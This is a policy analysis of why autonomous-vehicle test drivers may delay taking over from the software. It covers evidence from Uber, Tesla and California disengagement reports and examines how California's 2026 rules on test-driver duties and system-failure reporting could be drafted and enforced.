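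This comes closest to an admission that counting takeovers can discourage them, and the company had no obvious reason to invent the problem. But the explanation of how the measure might affect a driver came from the reporters, who did not identify a driver who had held back because of it. The test drivers' bonus scheme, as the NTSB described it, was based on professionalism, collaboration and initiative, with no mention of takeovers. The driver in the Tempe crash had received that bonus for the last quarter of 2017. After the crash, an internal review recommended changing the drivers' performance measures to reward safety. This suggests that the old measures were inadequate, but it does not show that they had rewarded waiting.

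Uber counted takeovers. BuzzFeed News' *Internal Metrics Show How Often Uber's Self-Driving Cars Need Human Help* reports that in one week of March 2017, drivers intervened about once every 0.67 miles on one Arizona road and once every 1.3 miles on another route. At the first rate, 100 miles of driving would include about 149 interventions, and avoiding one would improve the average by less than 1%, so an individual driver had little to gain by withholding a single takeover. A manager could have changed the average much more by discouraging takeovers across the whole fleet, but no published evidence shows that any manager did so.

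Managers had also received warnings about test drivers' conduct. Sherman (2018), in *Uber Reportedly Warned of Self-Driving Car Crashes Before April Fatality*, describes a leaked email that Robbie Miller, the head of Uber's self-driving truck operations, sent days before the crash. Miller wrote that the cars were often in accidents, usually because the driver behaved poorly or the technology was faulty, and that a car was damaged nearly every other day in February. That implies about 14 incidents that month. The NTSB listed only 37 crashes and incidents in autonomous mode over roughly 18 months, and in 33 of them another vehicle had struck Uber's. Miller's count may have included minor damage or manual driving. His email supports the case for closer supervision, but the passages Sherman quotes do not mention late takeovers.

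### Takeover times in California's early reports

Interviews and company documents can show pressure to wait, but measuring its effect requires data on what drivers did. California's first disengagement reports included takeover times from working test drivers. Dixit, Chand and Nair (2016), in *Autonomous Vehicles*, studied the reports for September 2014 to November 2015, when the companies drove 460,097 autonomous miles, 92% of them by Google. Only Google and Mercedes-Benz gave exact takeover times, while other companies gave upper limits such as "less than one second".

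After system failures, Google's drivers took an average of 0.83 seconds to resume control in 165 cases, and Mercedes-Benz's drivers took an average of 0.84 seconds in 487 cases. These averages are close to ordinary braking reaction times, but individual times varied widely. The standard deviation for Mercedes-Benz was 0.90 seconds, larger than the average. Since the times can't be negative, most must have been short and a few much longer, and those few matter most for safety.

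Reaction times rose slightly as each company accumulated miles. The correlation was statistically significant for both Mercedes-Benz (0.122) and Google (0.161), but distance accounted for only about 1.5% of the variation in reaction times at Mercedes-Benz and 2.6% at Google. Dixit and colleagues suggest that drivers came to trust the system more as it improved. That is plausible, but they used each company's running total of miles and had no figures for individual drivers. New staff, different roads or a change in the alerts could also have produced the increase.

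They also found that drivers chose to take over more often in months when the system itself disengaged more often, with a correlation of 0.73. They attribute this to lost trust, but there is a simpler explanation. The comparison combined two very different companies, Google with about 1.1 disengagements per 1,000 miles and Mercedes-Benz with about 980. Less mature software is likely to fail more often and give drivers more reasons to step in, so system disengagements and driver takeovers could rise together even if trust had no effect.

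A more serious limitation is that these times are measured from an alert. By then the driver has almost nothing to gain by waiting, because the system has already revealed the failure and a delay won't keep it out of the record. The data therefore show how quickly drivers respond when they have the least incentive to delay.

Alerts don't guarantee a quick response either. About 19 minutes before the Tempe crash, the system warned the test driver that it was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later, more than three times the average response time in California. But Uber's system sometimes gave early warnings that didn't require an instant reaction, and a single response can't show whether she was already distracted.

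In some of the Californian evidence, drivers acted in time. Google reported 69 takeovers that its drivers initiated for safety reasons, and in its simulations, 13 of those situations would have ended in a collision without the takeover. But the sample excludes any delay that ended without a takeover, and Google itself decided which takeovers were necessary for safety.

Later research has not solved this problem. *Automated Vehicle Disengagement Reaction Time Compared to Human Brake Reaction Time* extended the analysis to 2017 and compared the test drivers with people braking in cars and on motorcycles, but it also used the times that companies reported to California.

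### How well each motive is documented

The evidence is uneven, and a motive on the employer's side doesn't show that any driver acted on it. The table separates the two.

| Reason to wait | Evidence that the employer wanted or encouraged it | Evidence that drivers waited because of it |
|---|---|---|
| To see what the system would do | Strong: Tesla drivers and engineers described the practice and the reason for it | Good, but it rests on drivers' own accounts |
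| To avoid a supervisor's complaint | Good: Tesla drivers said supervisors objected to early takeovers | Fair: drivers feared for their jobs, but their training also told them to wait |
| To improve the company's own takeover figures | Fair: Uber acknowledged "perverse incentives" in its measures of progress | None in the accounts of Uber's programme |
| To keep an event out of a regulator's report | Weak: critics of California's reports inferred it from how the reports worked | None in the accounts of Tesla or Uber |

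None of these accounts contains direct evidence that a driver delayed a takeover to avoid a disengagement report. They include no testimony from such a driver, no instruction from a supervisor to keep the number down, and no enforcement case over such conduct. Such delays could have happened without appearing in these accounts, because a successful delay leaves no takeover to report and both the driver and the employer would have reason to keep quiet about it. Court files or internal messages could still reveal a case.

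A company that tests the same software in California and in a state without a reporting duty could provide better evidence by comparing how late and how hard its drivers brake when they take over on similar roads. Consistently later and harder braking in California would suggest that the reporting duty was affecting drivers. This would not be conclusive, because traffic and training may also differ between the states, but it would be far more useful than another average of reaction times after an alert.

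For now, it is reasonable to infer that disengagement reporting encourages drivers to wait, and a regulator can justify inexpensive precautions against that incentive. But the Tesla drivers described waiting in order to collect data, and they had no disengagement report to avoid, so changing what companies must report would not have removed their reason to wait.

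## Writing the duty to take over and removing reasons to wait

A duty to take over applies whatever the driver's reason for waiting, whether to collect data or to protect the company's reported numbers, so it can address delays that a change in reporting cannot. To work, the duty has to give the driver and the regulator a way to tell when the driver must act. The rules California adopted in April 2026 require companies to use drivers who are able to take over, but contain very little on when they must do so.

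### What California asks of a test driver

California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicles Express Terms* (2014) defined a test driver as a properly licensed person seated in the driver's seat and "capable of taking over active physical control" at any time. It assigned the driver no tasks. The 2026 definition, in section 227.02, adds the tasks of monitoring the road and supervising both the vehicle and the automated driving system. The driver must also be able to perform the fallback "immediately".

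California DMV's *Express Terms*, a revised draft from December 2025, also replaced "seated" with "physically located". The department explained that it added standing positions to a separate definition of the driver's seat because it had come across drivers who stand.

Section 227.32 lists the requirements a driver must meet before a company may test on public roads. The table compares the adopted requirements with the earlier ones. The earlier wording comes from the California Code of Regulations' *Requirements for Autonomous Vehicle Test Drivers*, current to January 2025, and from the marked-up draft by California DMV (2025).

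| Requirement | Before 2026 | Adopted in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness and control | Driver is in physical control, or is actively monitoring and able to take control | Driver has situational awareness, or is actively monitoring and able to take control |
| Traffic law | Obey the Vehicle Code and local regulation in both modes, except where safety demands otherwise | Adds the California Code of Regulations, and mentions vulnerable road users in the exception |
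| Knowledge and skill | Operate the vehicle safely in all the conditions of the test | Adds conditions that the vehicle can reasonably be expected to encounter |

The "or" in the awareness requirement is a drafting problem. It made sense in the old version, because the driver was either driving or monitoring. The department then replaced driving with situational awareness but kept the "or". Read literally, the new version doesn't require a driver who is aware of the situation either to monitor actively or to be able to take control.

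California DMV almost certainly did not intend the "or" to make awareness alone sufficient. In its explanation of the draft, the department wrote that the driver must maintain awareness and be capable of taking over. The definition in section 227.02 also requires the ability to take control, which resolves most of the problem. But the "or" from the April 2025 draft remains in the adopted text, and a company defending a driver who had looked away could argue that general awareness was enough. Another jurisdiction borrowing this sentence should replace "or" with "and".

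California DMV added the exception from traffic law in 2018, although it described the exception as an addition in 2025. In 2026, the department added an express mention of vulnerable road users to cover evasive manoeuvres that protect them. A test driver may therefore cross a solid line to avoid a cyclist, but the exception does not require the driver to do so.

### Ability to take over and the duty to do it

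Neither section orders the driver to take over at a given moment. The closest requirement is to obey traffic law while the system is driving. If the vehicle is about to run a red light, the driver must stop it to comply. But a driver who brakes hard just short of the line has still complied, however late the decision. A driver who waits also complies if the vehicle corrects itself before an offence occurs.

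Suppose a recording shows that the driver watched the cyclist for a second and a half while the vehicle failed to slow, then braked hard and stopped a foot short of her. The driver was aware of the situation and able to take control, and may have broken no traffic law. Most people would call the takeover late, but the DMV would struggle to find a breach of section 227.32.

Under its rules, the California DMV may also restrict, suspend or revoke a testing permit if any act or omission by the company, its employees or its contractors leads it to find that the company's operations pose an unreasonable risk. One near miss would be weak evidence for that finding. An instruction to drivers across the fleet to wait before taking over would be much stronger evidence, and the department would not have to prove that any particular takeover came too late.

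These sanctions apply to the company, and the sections on permits contain no penalty for the driver. A restriction can limit the number of vehicles, the hours or the roads, or require support personnel in the vehicle. The department normally gives 15 days' notice before a suspension, but must act immediately if there is an imminent hazard. After a suspension, the company must stop testing until it has described how it dealt with the problem.

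The penalty F from the earlier model reaches the driver only if the employer passes it on. This is right when the employer wanted the delay, because the penalty falls on whoever benefits. It works less well against a driver who waited out of curiosity, though it gives the employer a reason to look for such drivers.

The DMV may find it easier to enforce rules on training material than rules on a driver's conduct. A company must send the DMV its revised course outline within ten business days of a material change. If the company teaches drivers to brake late, it must either include that lesson in the outline or omit it, and interviews with a few former drivers could expose the omission. It is much harder to prove from a vehicle log that one driver waited half a second too long.

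In explaining the final definition, California DMV wrote that the driver must be able to perform the fallback "whenever necessary to ensure traffic safety". With a small change, the regulation would require the driver to perform it whenever necessary, rather than only be able to. The department could then treat a late takeover as a breach in itself.

Even then, the rule should not call this duty "fallback." The rules define fallback as a response to a system failure or to the vehicle leaving its operational design domain, and the driver approaching the cyclist does not know whether either has happened. A driver with a duty to perform the fallback could argue that no duty arose until the failure was certain. The duty should depend instead on what the driver can see at the time.

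### Choosing a trigger

The simplest rule requires drivers to take over when they judge it necessary. It works in situations that nobody foresaw, and it lets the driver weigh the danger of braking with a truck close behind. But if the rule excuses any driver who honestly saw no need to take over, it is almost impossible to enforce, since a driver who waited can always say that the vehicle seemed about to slow down. The employer can also shape the driver's judgement in training. A standard based on what a careful test driver would have done removes the enforcement problem and reduces the employer's influence, because a company could not lower the standard by training its drivers to be less cautious.

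A list of situations where the driver must take over gives much clearer instructions. Aurora's planned takeovers before unprotected left turns worked this way, and an inspector can check compliance from a map and a log. The list can also change with the software, so drivers can be required to take over for a fault found the day before. However, the list can't cover unknown faults, which road tests exist to find. A driver may also read it as permission to wait in all other situations.

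Detours for heavy trucks would fit well in a list of situations that require the test driver to take over. Police or road crews may divert a truck onto streets the company did not design its system to handle, and California DMV gave that possibility as a reason for defining detours in the rules. A regulator could require the test driver to resume manual driving at the first diversion sign. Neither the adopted Section 227.32 nor its April 2025 draft includes this requirement. The adopted rules address detours in the application for a driverless testing permit, in which the company must explain how its truck will operate when an emergency, bad weather or construction closes the normal route.

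A measured margin seems more objective. The usual measure is time to collision, the distance to an obstacle divided by the speed at which the vehicle is approaching it. In the earlier stopping example, a vehicle travelling at 15 metres per second was 45 metres from a stationary obstacle, so its time to collision was 3 seconds.

A single threshold in seconds fails because stopping takes longer at higher speeds. If the driver's reaction time is t, the speed is v and the braking rate is a, the vehicle needs a distance of vt + v²/2a to stop. Dividing by v gives the shortest time to collision at which the driver can still decide to brake and avoid a crash:

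t + v/2a

The table uses the same reaction time of 0.8 seconds and the same braking rate of 7 metres per second every second as before.

| Speed | Distance needed to stop | Shortest time to collision for a safe decision |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s (11 mph) | 5.8 m | 1.2 s |
| 15 m/s (34 mph) | 28.1 m | 1.9 s |
| 30 m/s (67 mph) | 88.3 m | 2.9 s |

A rule that required a takeover 2 seconds from an obstacle would be just adequate at 15 metres per second. At 30 metres per second, the driver would have 60 metres left, use 24 of them reacting, and hit the obstacle at about 20 metres per second, or 45 miles an hour. At 5 metres per second, the same rule would require a takeover 10 metres behind every stopped car, which would make testing in slow traffic pointless.

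The braking the driver would need is a better measure because it takes speed into account. Suppose the rule called a takeover late if stopping then required braking at more than 4 metres per second squared. At 15 metres per second, the driver would have to decide at least 40 metres from the obstacle, about a third of a second after the example begins. At 30 metres per second, the distance would be about 137 metres. California already requires companies to report hard braking by the automated system above a numerical threshold, so adding a threshold for the driver's braking would not be unusual.

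Drivers cannot calculate this margin while driving, and the vehicle cannot do so reliably. Software that has not detected a cyclist will not predict a collision with her. In Tempe, Uber's system still predicted no conflict three seconds after its radar had detected the pedestrian. The margin also captures little of the danger when a vehicle passes a cyclist too closely, because their paths may not cross until she swerves. It is therefore more useful for choosing which takeovers to review afterwards than as the driver's signal to act.

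The most cautious option is to require drivers to take over whenever they have any doubt. Companies are familiar with this idea. Nobody can tell a one-in-500 risk from a one-in-10,000 risk by looking through a windscreen, so a driver who acts on any doubt will come closer to the public's threshold than one who tries to estimate the odds.

Precautionary takeovers use up little test mileage. Suppose each one leads to a quarter of a mile of manual driving before the driver switches the system back on. A thousand takeovers would then use up 250 miles, or 0.5% of the 50,000 test miles that a light vehicle needs. The loss of data is more serious, because testers never see what the vehicle was about to do. Frequent sudden braking could also cause rear-end collisions. And a reviewer cannot prove that a driver felt doubt, which again makes a duty based on personal judgement hard to enforce.

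A rule can avoid most of these weaknesses by asking whether there was reason for doubt, and by adding a list for the faults that the company knows about. It might read:

> A test driver shall take over as soon as a careful test driver would have reason to doubt that the vehicle will respond safely. The driver shall also take over before any situation the company has listed as one the current software cannot handle. Neither duty applies while taking over would be more dangerous than waiting. A company shall not instruct, reward or pressure a test driver to delay a takeover.

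The last sentence is aimed at training like Tesla's. It would have to cover driver assistance programmes as well, or a company could avoid it by classifying its system as driver assistance.

### Learning from an early takeover

When a driver takes over early, engineers lose the chance to see what the vehicle would have done, and a rule that ignores this loss will meet resistance. Re-simulation recovers part of that information by replaying the recorded takeover in software to estimate how the vehicle would have behaved.

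The vehicle first has to record the sensor data, the system's list of detected objects, its planned path, its commands to the steering and brakes, and the exact software version. Engineers then find the last instant before the driver's hands or feet affected the vehicle, and start the simulation there with the same speed, position and surroundings.

From that point, the simulator leaves out the driver's braking and lets the software control a virtual copy of the vehicle. A model of the tyres and brakes converts the software's commands into movement. The engineers can make the other road users repeat their recorded movements or use models that respond to the virtual vehicle. They run the scene many times with small changes in timing and position, and record how close the vehicle came to the cyclist and whether it hit her. After correcting a fault, they can run the same scene on the new software.

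The hardest part is predicting how other people would have reacted. Suppose the vehicle was travelling at 11 metres per second and was 22 metres, or two seconds, from the point where the cyclist would enter its path. In the recording, the driver brakes, and the cyclist notices and moves out two seconds later. If the simulator removes the braking but repeats her movement exactly, the virtual vehicle hits her. But she might have stayed behind the parked van if she had seen the vehicle approaching at full speed, so the simulated crash may be false.

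The error can also make the software look safer than it is. If the driver sounded the horn while braking and this kept the cyclist back, the recording shows an empty lane. The virtual vehicle drives through it without hitting anyone, although the cyclist might have moved into the lane if the horn hadn't sounded.

Sensor data become less useful as the virtual vehicle moves away from the real one. If the driver brakes at 5 metres per second squared, the real vehicle travels 8.5 metres in the first second and the virtual one travels 11, a gap of 2.5 metres that grows to 10 metres after two seconds. The recorded camera images then show the street from the wrong place, so the engineers have to generate artificial ones.

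A simulation can also leave out the fault it should reproduce. If engineers enter the cyclist as an already detected object, they test how the software plans around her but not whether it would have detected her. The same problem arises if the failure came from a loose cable or an overloaded computer that the simulator does not model.

Re-simulation works best over the short period that a waiting driver wants to know about. Other road users also need time to react, so most of their movements in the first 0.8 seconds or so would have been the same with or without the takeover. Re-simulation can therefore be used to determine fairly reliably whether the vehicle was about to brake. It is less reliable for determining whether the vehicle would have hit the cyclist, especially if the driver acted early.

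Companies can check their simulators against recordings of drives in which nobody took over. Engineers choose a moment in a recording, hide the rest, simulate what happens next and compare the result with the real drive. This check leaves out the most dangerous moments, because drivers take over in those. Engineers can stage some of them on a closed track with a dummy cyclist.

Google's first California report is an early example of the method. If its simulations of the 69 safety takeovers were right, 56 were unnecessary and the other 13 prevented crashes. Simulation let Google estimate this without drivers having to let the crashes happen. However, Google also built the simulator, so the figure of 13 is an interested party's prediction.

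That is a good reason to keep the engineers' use of simulation separate from the regulator's count. The adopted rules do this by requiring companies to report system failures whatever a simulation predicts. A company can then use re-simulation to improve its software but not to shorten its report.

Re-simulation weakens the claim that a company can learn only if its drivers wait before taking over. It would not satisfy every engineer behind a programme like Tesla's Project Rodeo, because some wanted to see the real car in real traffic. A company that still wants its drivers to wait should have to show what it could not learn from a recording or a closed track.

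### Making early takeovers safe for the driver's job

A driver will still hesitate if each early takeover leads to an awkward conversation with a supervisor. The employer controls most of c, what the driver personally loses by taking over, and can reduce it more easily than a regulator can raise a penalty.

Companies should therefore not set targets for keeping takeovers low, whether for a driver, a shift or a team. A team target can be worse than an individual one, because a driver who takes over often then faces complaints from colleagues as well as the supervisor. Companies also must not reward low takeover counts through bonuses, shift assignments, contract renewals or promotions. Contractors need the same protection, since California lets companies use them as test drivers and a company can stop offering them work without formally dismissing them.

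Engineers should still ask why a driver took over, because the answer may be the best description of the fault they get. The person asking should have no say over the driver's pay, and should ask after every takeover in the sample, including those that turned out to be necessary. If only apparently needless takeovers lead to questions, drivers will soon take being asked as a sign that they shouldn't have taken over.

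Reviews should concentrate on late takeovers. A company that reviews only crashes and complaints will miss nearly all the delays that ended well. It can find more by searching its logs for takeovers that needed hard braking and by adding a random sample of drives in which the driver did nothing. To limit hindsight bias, the reviewer should first see each recording only up to the moment of decision, without knowing how it ended.

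The earlier model gives a rough idea of how much reviewing is enough. With a penalty of 1,000, the driver in the example would act only if the chance of detecting a late takeover exceeded one in 20. If reviewers recognise half of the late takeovers they see, the company would have to review more than one in ten of the drives or takeovers in which lateness could occur. Searching the logs automatically would take much less work than watching every recording.

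A second operator frees the driver from recording and may notice that the driver is tired or has stopped watching the road. But an engineer in the passenger seat who wants to see a manoeuvre finish can put more pressure on the driver to wait than any written target. The company should make clear that the second operator may call for a takeover but must never ask the driver to delay one. Section 227.32 does not require a second person, though the DMV can require support personnel as a permit restriction.

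Deliberate tests of the vehicle's limits belong on a closed track. Track results will not cover every situation on public streets, but a late takeover there endangers people who never agreed to take part in the test.

Industry guidance can supply detail that would be awkward to put in a regulation. The 2020 revision of SAE International's J3018 covers road tests of prototype Level 3 to 5 systems with a fallback test driver in the vehicle. It does not cover tests of driver assistance, so making it compulsory would leave out the kind of programme that has produced the best evidence of drivers deliberately waiting to take over. A regulator could also adopt the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium's principle that the test driver's sole responsibility is safety. Any instruction to delay a takeover to collect data would be hard to reconcile with that principle.

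### Protected reporting and the comparison with aviation

Some late takeovers will come to light only if the driver admits to them. Aviation has long encouraged such admissions. In the United States, pilots and other aviation workers can report unsafe events to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. The space agency NASA runs the system instead of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can punish pilots. NASA removes names before it shares what it has learned.

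The FAA does not use these reports in enforcement, except where they concern accidents or crimes. A pilot who files within ten days can also avoid a penalty for a violation the FAA discovers another way, if the violation was inadvertent and the pilot meets some other conditions. This gives pilots a reason to report quickly, and the system receives accounts of mistakes that did not cause accidents.

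A similar scheme would suit the driver who trusted the software too much and braked late. That driver knows what the vehicle seemed to be doing and why waiting felt safe, which the cabin camera cannot record. The driver's report could lead the company to correct its training before another driver makes the same mistake.

The comparison fails because pilots and test drivers fear punishment from different parties. A pilot worries about losing a certificate that the FAA controls, so the FAA's promise not to punish gives substantial protection. A test driver in California worries mainly about the employer, and the same promise from the DMV would give little protection, since the DMV's sanctions fall on the company anyway. Protection for test drivers would have to bind the employer. The Aviation Safety Action Program is a closer model, because airlines agree with the FAA on how to treat employees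 who report, often with a union as a party.

Anonymity is also harder to provide. California's basic permit fee covers up to ten vehicles and 20 test drivers, and a company of that size can identify the driver from the time and street corner, both of which are in the vehicle's log. An outside body could combine reports from several companies before publishing anything, but the driver's own employer would often still recognise the event.

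The exclusion of deliberate acts causes the most trouble. It makes sense for pilots, because few airlines want their crews to break safety rules on purpose. But a scheme copied from aviation would leave drivers like Tesla's unprotected when they report deliberately delaying a takeover, which is the conduct a regulator most needs to hear about. A scheme for test drivers should therefore protect a driver who reports an instruction to delay, even if the driver followed it, and deny the company protection for giving it.

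## Deciding which events must be reported

After a test driver takes over, the company has to decide whether to report the event to the regulator. California's former rule required a report if safe operation had required the takeover, while the rules adopted in April 2026 require one if the driver was responding to a malfunction. In both cases the company makes that judgement about its own vehicle. If the driver waits and the vehicle recovers by itself, neither rule clearly requires a report.

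### The yearly disengagement report

Former section 227.50 of the California Code of Regulations, *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*, covered the two kinds of disengagement described earlier: a detected failure of the technology and a takeover needed immediately for safe operation. A separate clause covered vehicles without a driver.

Human drivers, rather than the technology, initiated an average of 86% of the disengagements that companies reported for 2022 and 2023, according to the US Department of Transportation's *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with ADS* (2024). Some of those drivers ended automated driving as a precaution.

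Each yearly report covered December to November and was due on 1 January. For every disengagement, the company gave the type of road, whether a driver was on board, and who or what had initiated the disengagement. The company also described the cause in plain language, including any relevant weather, traffic or construction. The report listed each vehicle's autonomous miles by month. California DMV (2020) announced in February that it had received 60 of these reports, covering about 2.88 million autonomous miles.

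New permit holders had longer to report. Their first report covered the period from the permit date to 30 November of the following year, so a company that received its permit on 1 January 2022 didn't have to report until 1 January 2024. By then it could have been testing for two years, and the report would have covered the first 23 months.

The information companies had to report did not show whether a driver had acted late. It did not include the vehicle's speed, its distance from the hazard or how hard the driver braked. Entries could have been identical for a driver who braked two seconds before the last safe moment and one who stopped a foot short of a cyclist.

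### How companies could filter takeovers

The rule covered only some takeovers, so a company had to sort them before reporting. It could first remove the routine ones, such as a switch to manual driving at the end of a route. For each of the rest, it had to decide whether safe operation had required the driver to act. It could use re-simulation, as Google did, to estimate what would have happened if the driver had not taken over.

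The word "requires" was ambiguous. If it referred to what the driver could see at the time, braking for the cyclist was reportable even if the vehicle was about to slow down. If it referred to what would have happened without the driver, the same takeover was not reportable once a replay showed the vehicle stopping by itself.

Suppose a company's drivers take over 1,000 times in a year, and 600 of those takeovers are routine. Replays suggest that the vehicle would have coped in 340 of the other 400, so the company reports 60. If it had judged the same takeovers by what the drivers could see, it might have reported most of the 400.

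Filtering does reduce a driver's reluctance to take over. In the earlier model, reporting added 30 to the driver's disincentive to take over. If only 60 of 400 non-routine takeovers reach the regulator, the expected addition falls to 4.5. A driver who knows that the company will leave out harmless events has less reason to wait and see whether this one is harmless.

But the pressure then shifts to the people who classify takeovers. An engineer reviewing a borderline takeover works for the company whose record is at stake, and may well class it as routine. The regulator had little chance of noticing, because Section 227.50 required companies to retain data on disengagements only under its own narrow definition of the term. A company therefore did not have to report a takeover it classed as unnecessary or keep data on it.

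A company that understates a report makes a less serious mistake than a driver who brakes late, because the understated report injures nobody that day. But it does harm later if the regulator relies on it when deciding whether the vehicle can run without a driver.

### The bill that would have expanded reporting

In 2024 two members of the state assembly tried to widen the duty. California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 3061* (2024), as amended that April, would have required companies to report every disengagement, collision and traffic violation from 31 July 2025, both in testing and in commercial service. According to the bill's findings, the DMV collected no data once a company moved from testing to full deployment, and the data it did collect were inconsistent with what companies gave the federal government.

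The bill would have replaced a yearly summary with individual incident reports, on deadlines no longer than the federal ones. Companies would also have filed quarterly summaries, and the DMV would have published the reports within 30 days of receiving them. Making each takeover more visible would have given companies more reason to discourage takeovers. The bill also kept almost the same definition of a disengagement, which still depended on whether safe operation required one, so companies could have continued to filter which takeovers they reported.

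Its treatment of traffic violations dealt better with delay. If a driver waits while the vehicle runs a red light, the violation is reportable whether or not anyone takes over. The bill also allowed members of the public with direct evidence of an incident to file their own reports.

The governor vetoed the bill on 27 September 2024. Seven months later the DMV published its own proposal.

### How the DMV replaced disengagement reports

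The DMV's draft of 25 April 2025 kept disengagement reporting. It used the term "dynamic driving task performance relevant system failure" only in the rules for commercial deployment. Written comments closed on 9 June. The next day, manufacturers, privacy and consumer advocates, and local transport agencies attended the department's hearing in San Francisco.

The industry opposed any expansion of disengagement reporting. The California DMV accepted its objections, and in the revised text of 3 December 2025 it dropped the reports altogether and moved the system failure definition into the testing rules. According to the DMV's *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text*, commenters had asked for the reports to be replaced in this way. A second revision in January 2026 gave companies 120 days to prepare, and the state adopted the rules on 28 April 2026.

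The department's three reasons were that reporting routine events burdened companies, that those events obscured the serious ones, and that disengagements have a weak connection with safety. According to California DMV's summary, commenters had argued that disengagements had "the least direct nexus with safety" of the measures under discussion, because drivers often switch the system off for discretionary or operational reasons.

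The complaint about routine events is overstated, because the former rule, section 227.50, was narrower than California DMV's description of it. The DMV said the rule required reports of "any deactivation of autonomous mode", including precautionary and routine ones, but a company never had to report switching the system off at the end of a shift. The federal study found that some companies did report precautionary takeovers, so there was probably some over-reporting. A clearer definition could have reduced it without exempting every takeover that didn't involve a malfunction.

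A better reason is that the number of disengagements is only weakly connected with safety. A company that tells its drivers to take over at the first doubt will have more disengagements than a company with the same software and bolder drivers. The total therefore reflects the drivers' caution as well as the quality of the system, and a safety measure should not penalize caution.

There is still a case for keeping the reports. The findings in Assembly Bill 3061 refer to a public interest in "the highest level of transparency", and a takeover without a malfunction can still reveal a situation that the software handles badly. Aurora's Chris Urmson had instead suggested that the DMV join other agencies in talking regularly with the companies, according to Claims Journal's *California Releases Autonomous Mileage Reports Car Makers Love to Hate* (2020). These talks could give the regulator the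 context that a count lacks, but the public would learn nothing from them.

The DMV's explanations of the new definition and the new reporting section concern burden, relevance and data quality. The DMV did not say that reporting discouraged drivers from taking over, although Urmson and the blogger brad had made that argument years earlier. The new rule may still weaken the incentive to delay, but it is not evidence that the DMV accepted that the incentive affected drivers.

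### What companies must report now

The text that California DMV adopted defines a system failure as a malfunction in the automated driving system or another vehicle system that prevents the automated system from reliably doing its part of the driving on a sustained basis. The definition includes cases where the system's performance is "degraded or inhibited".

A company testing with a driver must report each time the driver took over, or performed the fallback, in response to such a failure. Companies may no longer use simulations to shorten the report, which was one way they previously filtered out events.

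Each report gives the date, the time and the coordinates to four decimal places, accurate to roughly 11 metres. It also explains the cause in plain language, using categories such as software, hardware, weather, construction, loss of communication and the actions of other road users. A company with no failures in the month must report that too, so the DMV can tell whether a report is missing.

The required entries still do not show whether the driver was late. They omit the vehicle's speed and the driver's braking, and they no longer record who or what ended the automated driving. The DMV can ask for more, including camera footage and up to 30 seconds of sensor and vehicle data from before the event. Those records could reveal a late takeover, but only if the department has a reason to ask for them.

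The other reporting duties depend on the permit. The table combines the adopted testing rules with the deployment schedule in the California DMV's *Statement of Reasons for the Second Modified Regulatory Text*. Crash reports follow a separate federal timetable under all three permits.

| Permit | What the company reports | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Testing with a driver | Takeovers in response to system failures, miles driven, hard braking | Monthly |
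| Driverless testing | Immobilisations, miles driven, hard braking | Monthly |
| Commercial deployment | Immobilisations, system failures, miles driven | Quarterly |

An immobilisation occurs when a driverless vehicle stops and a person has to intervene to get it moving. The company reports how long the vehicle was stopped, how it was moved, and whether it blocked emergency vehicles or stood on rail tracks. Driverless tests have no test driver to take over, so this report serves some of the same purpose as the system failure report.

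The hard-braking report covers events in which the automated system itself slows the vehicle by at least 3 metres per second, braking at more than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second, on a road with a speed limit of 35 miles an hour or more. The DMV set the 35-mile-an-hour threshold to avoid collecting reports of harmless stops on slower streets, where it considered unexpected braking less likely to cause a collision.

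The monthly duties in the testing rules begin 120 days after the rules take effect. Counting from 28 April 2026, that is 26 August. September is the first full month, and its system failure reports are due on 15 October 2026.

Takeovers during nearly nine months of testing, from December 2025 to late August 2026, may never appear in a routine report. The last full yearly report covered the period to 30 November 2025, and the adopted rules require no disengagement report for the months that followed. A company that applies for a driverless permit must still list its system failures for the previous year, which will recover part of the record. A regulator that copies the change could avoid this gap by keeping the old report until the new one starts.

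### Five events under both definitions

The five invented events below show how the two rules differ. Each involves a test vehicle with a driver on a public road.

| Event | Former disengagement report | System failure report |
|---|---|---|
| A sensor fails, an alert sounds and the driver takes over | Yes | Yes, if the fault prevents reliable driving |
| The driver takes over out of caution, and re-simulation finds that the vehicle would have coped | Probably not, if the company relied on the replay | No, unless there was a malfunction |
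| The system misreads a pedestrian without flagging a fault, and the driver brakes in time | Yes, if safe operation required it | Unclear |
| The driver switches the system off at the end of a shift | No | No |
| The driver waits through a near miss, and the vehicle recovers | No | No, on the DMV's reading |

The failed sensor is the simplest case because the system itself has detected the fault. But if a second sensor covers the same area, the company might argue that the system could still drive reliably and that the takeover does not have to be reported.

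The rule change helps drivers who take over out of caution, because the company no longer has to prove with a replay that the takeover was unnecessary. If the system was working properly, the company leaves the event out of its report, however nervous the driver was. It must include the event if engineers find that a malfunction caused the vehicle's behaviour, even when the replay ends harmlessly.

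The phrase "in response to" could cause disputes. Suppose the driver brakes because the vehicle is drifting towards a parked car, and engineers later trace the drift to a steering fault. The company should report the event because the driver was responding to the fault's effect, even without knowing about the fault. But if the driver braked because of a ball in the road, and the log shows an unrelated camera fault at the same moment, the takeover was not a response to the failure. On the DMV's reading, the company could leave it out.

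Neither rule requires the company to report the near miss, because the automated driving never ended. If the company could be sure that every near miss would end like this one, it could keep its reportable events to a minimum by telling its drivers not to touch the controls.

After describing the takeovers that companies must report, section 227.56 of the adopted text adds that "all" system failures "shall be reported", regardless of simulations. Read alone, this would cover a malfunction that the driver waited out. But California DMV explained that the requirement applies only when a test driver takes over or performs the fallback, and companies will naturally follow that explanation. If failures had to be reported whether or not the driver took over, a driver could no longer keep a malfunction off the record by waiting, provided the vehicle's log could identify it.

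The DMV will learn of some near misses through the hard-braking report. Suppose a vehicle travels at 15 metres per second towards a stationary obstacle, and the system brakes only when the obstacle is 20 metres away. To stop in time, the vehicle must decelerate at 5.6 metres per second squared or more, above the reporting threshold. If the speed limit is 35 miles an hour or more, the company must report the event, including the range of 20 metres and the closing speed of 15 metres per second.

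With the reaction time and braking assumed earlier, a driver at that speed has to decide to brake at least 28.1 metres from the obstacle. The driver in this example passed that point about half a second before the system reacted, and never touched the brake. The DMV could use the report to investigate that moment, whether the cause was deliberate delay, misplaced trust or inattention.

The encounter with the cyclist on a city street could easily fall outside this report, because many such streets have speed limits below 35 miles an hour. It would also go unreported if the vehicle steered around her without braking. From 1 July 2026, police officers who see an automated vehicle break a traffic law can issue a notice, which the company must pass to the DMV within 72 hours. This covers a violation that happens while the driver waits to take over, but only if an officer sees it.

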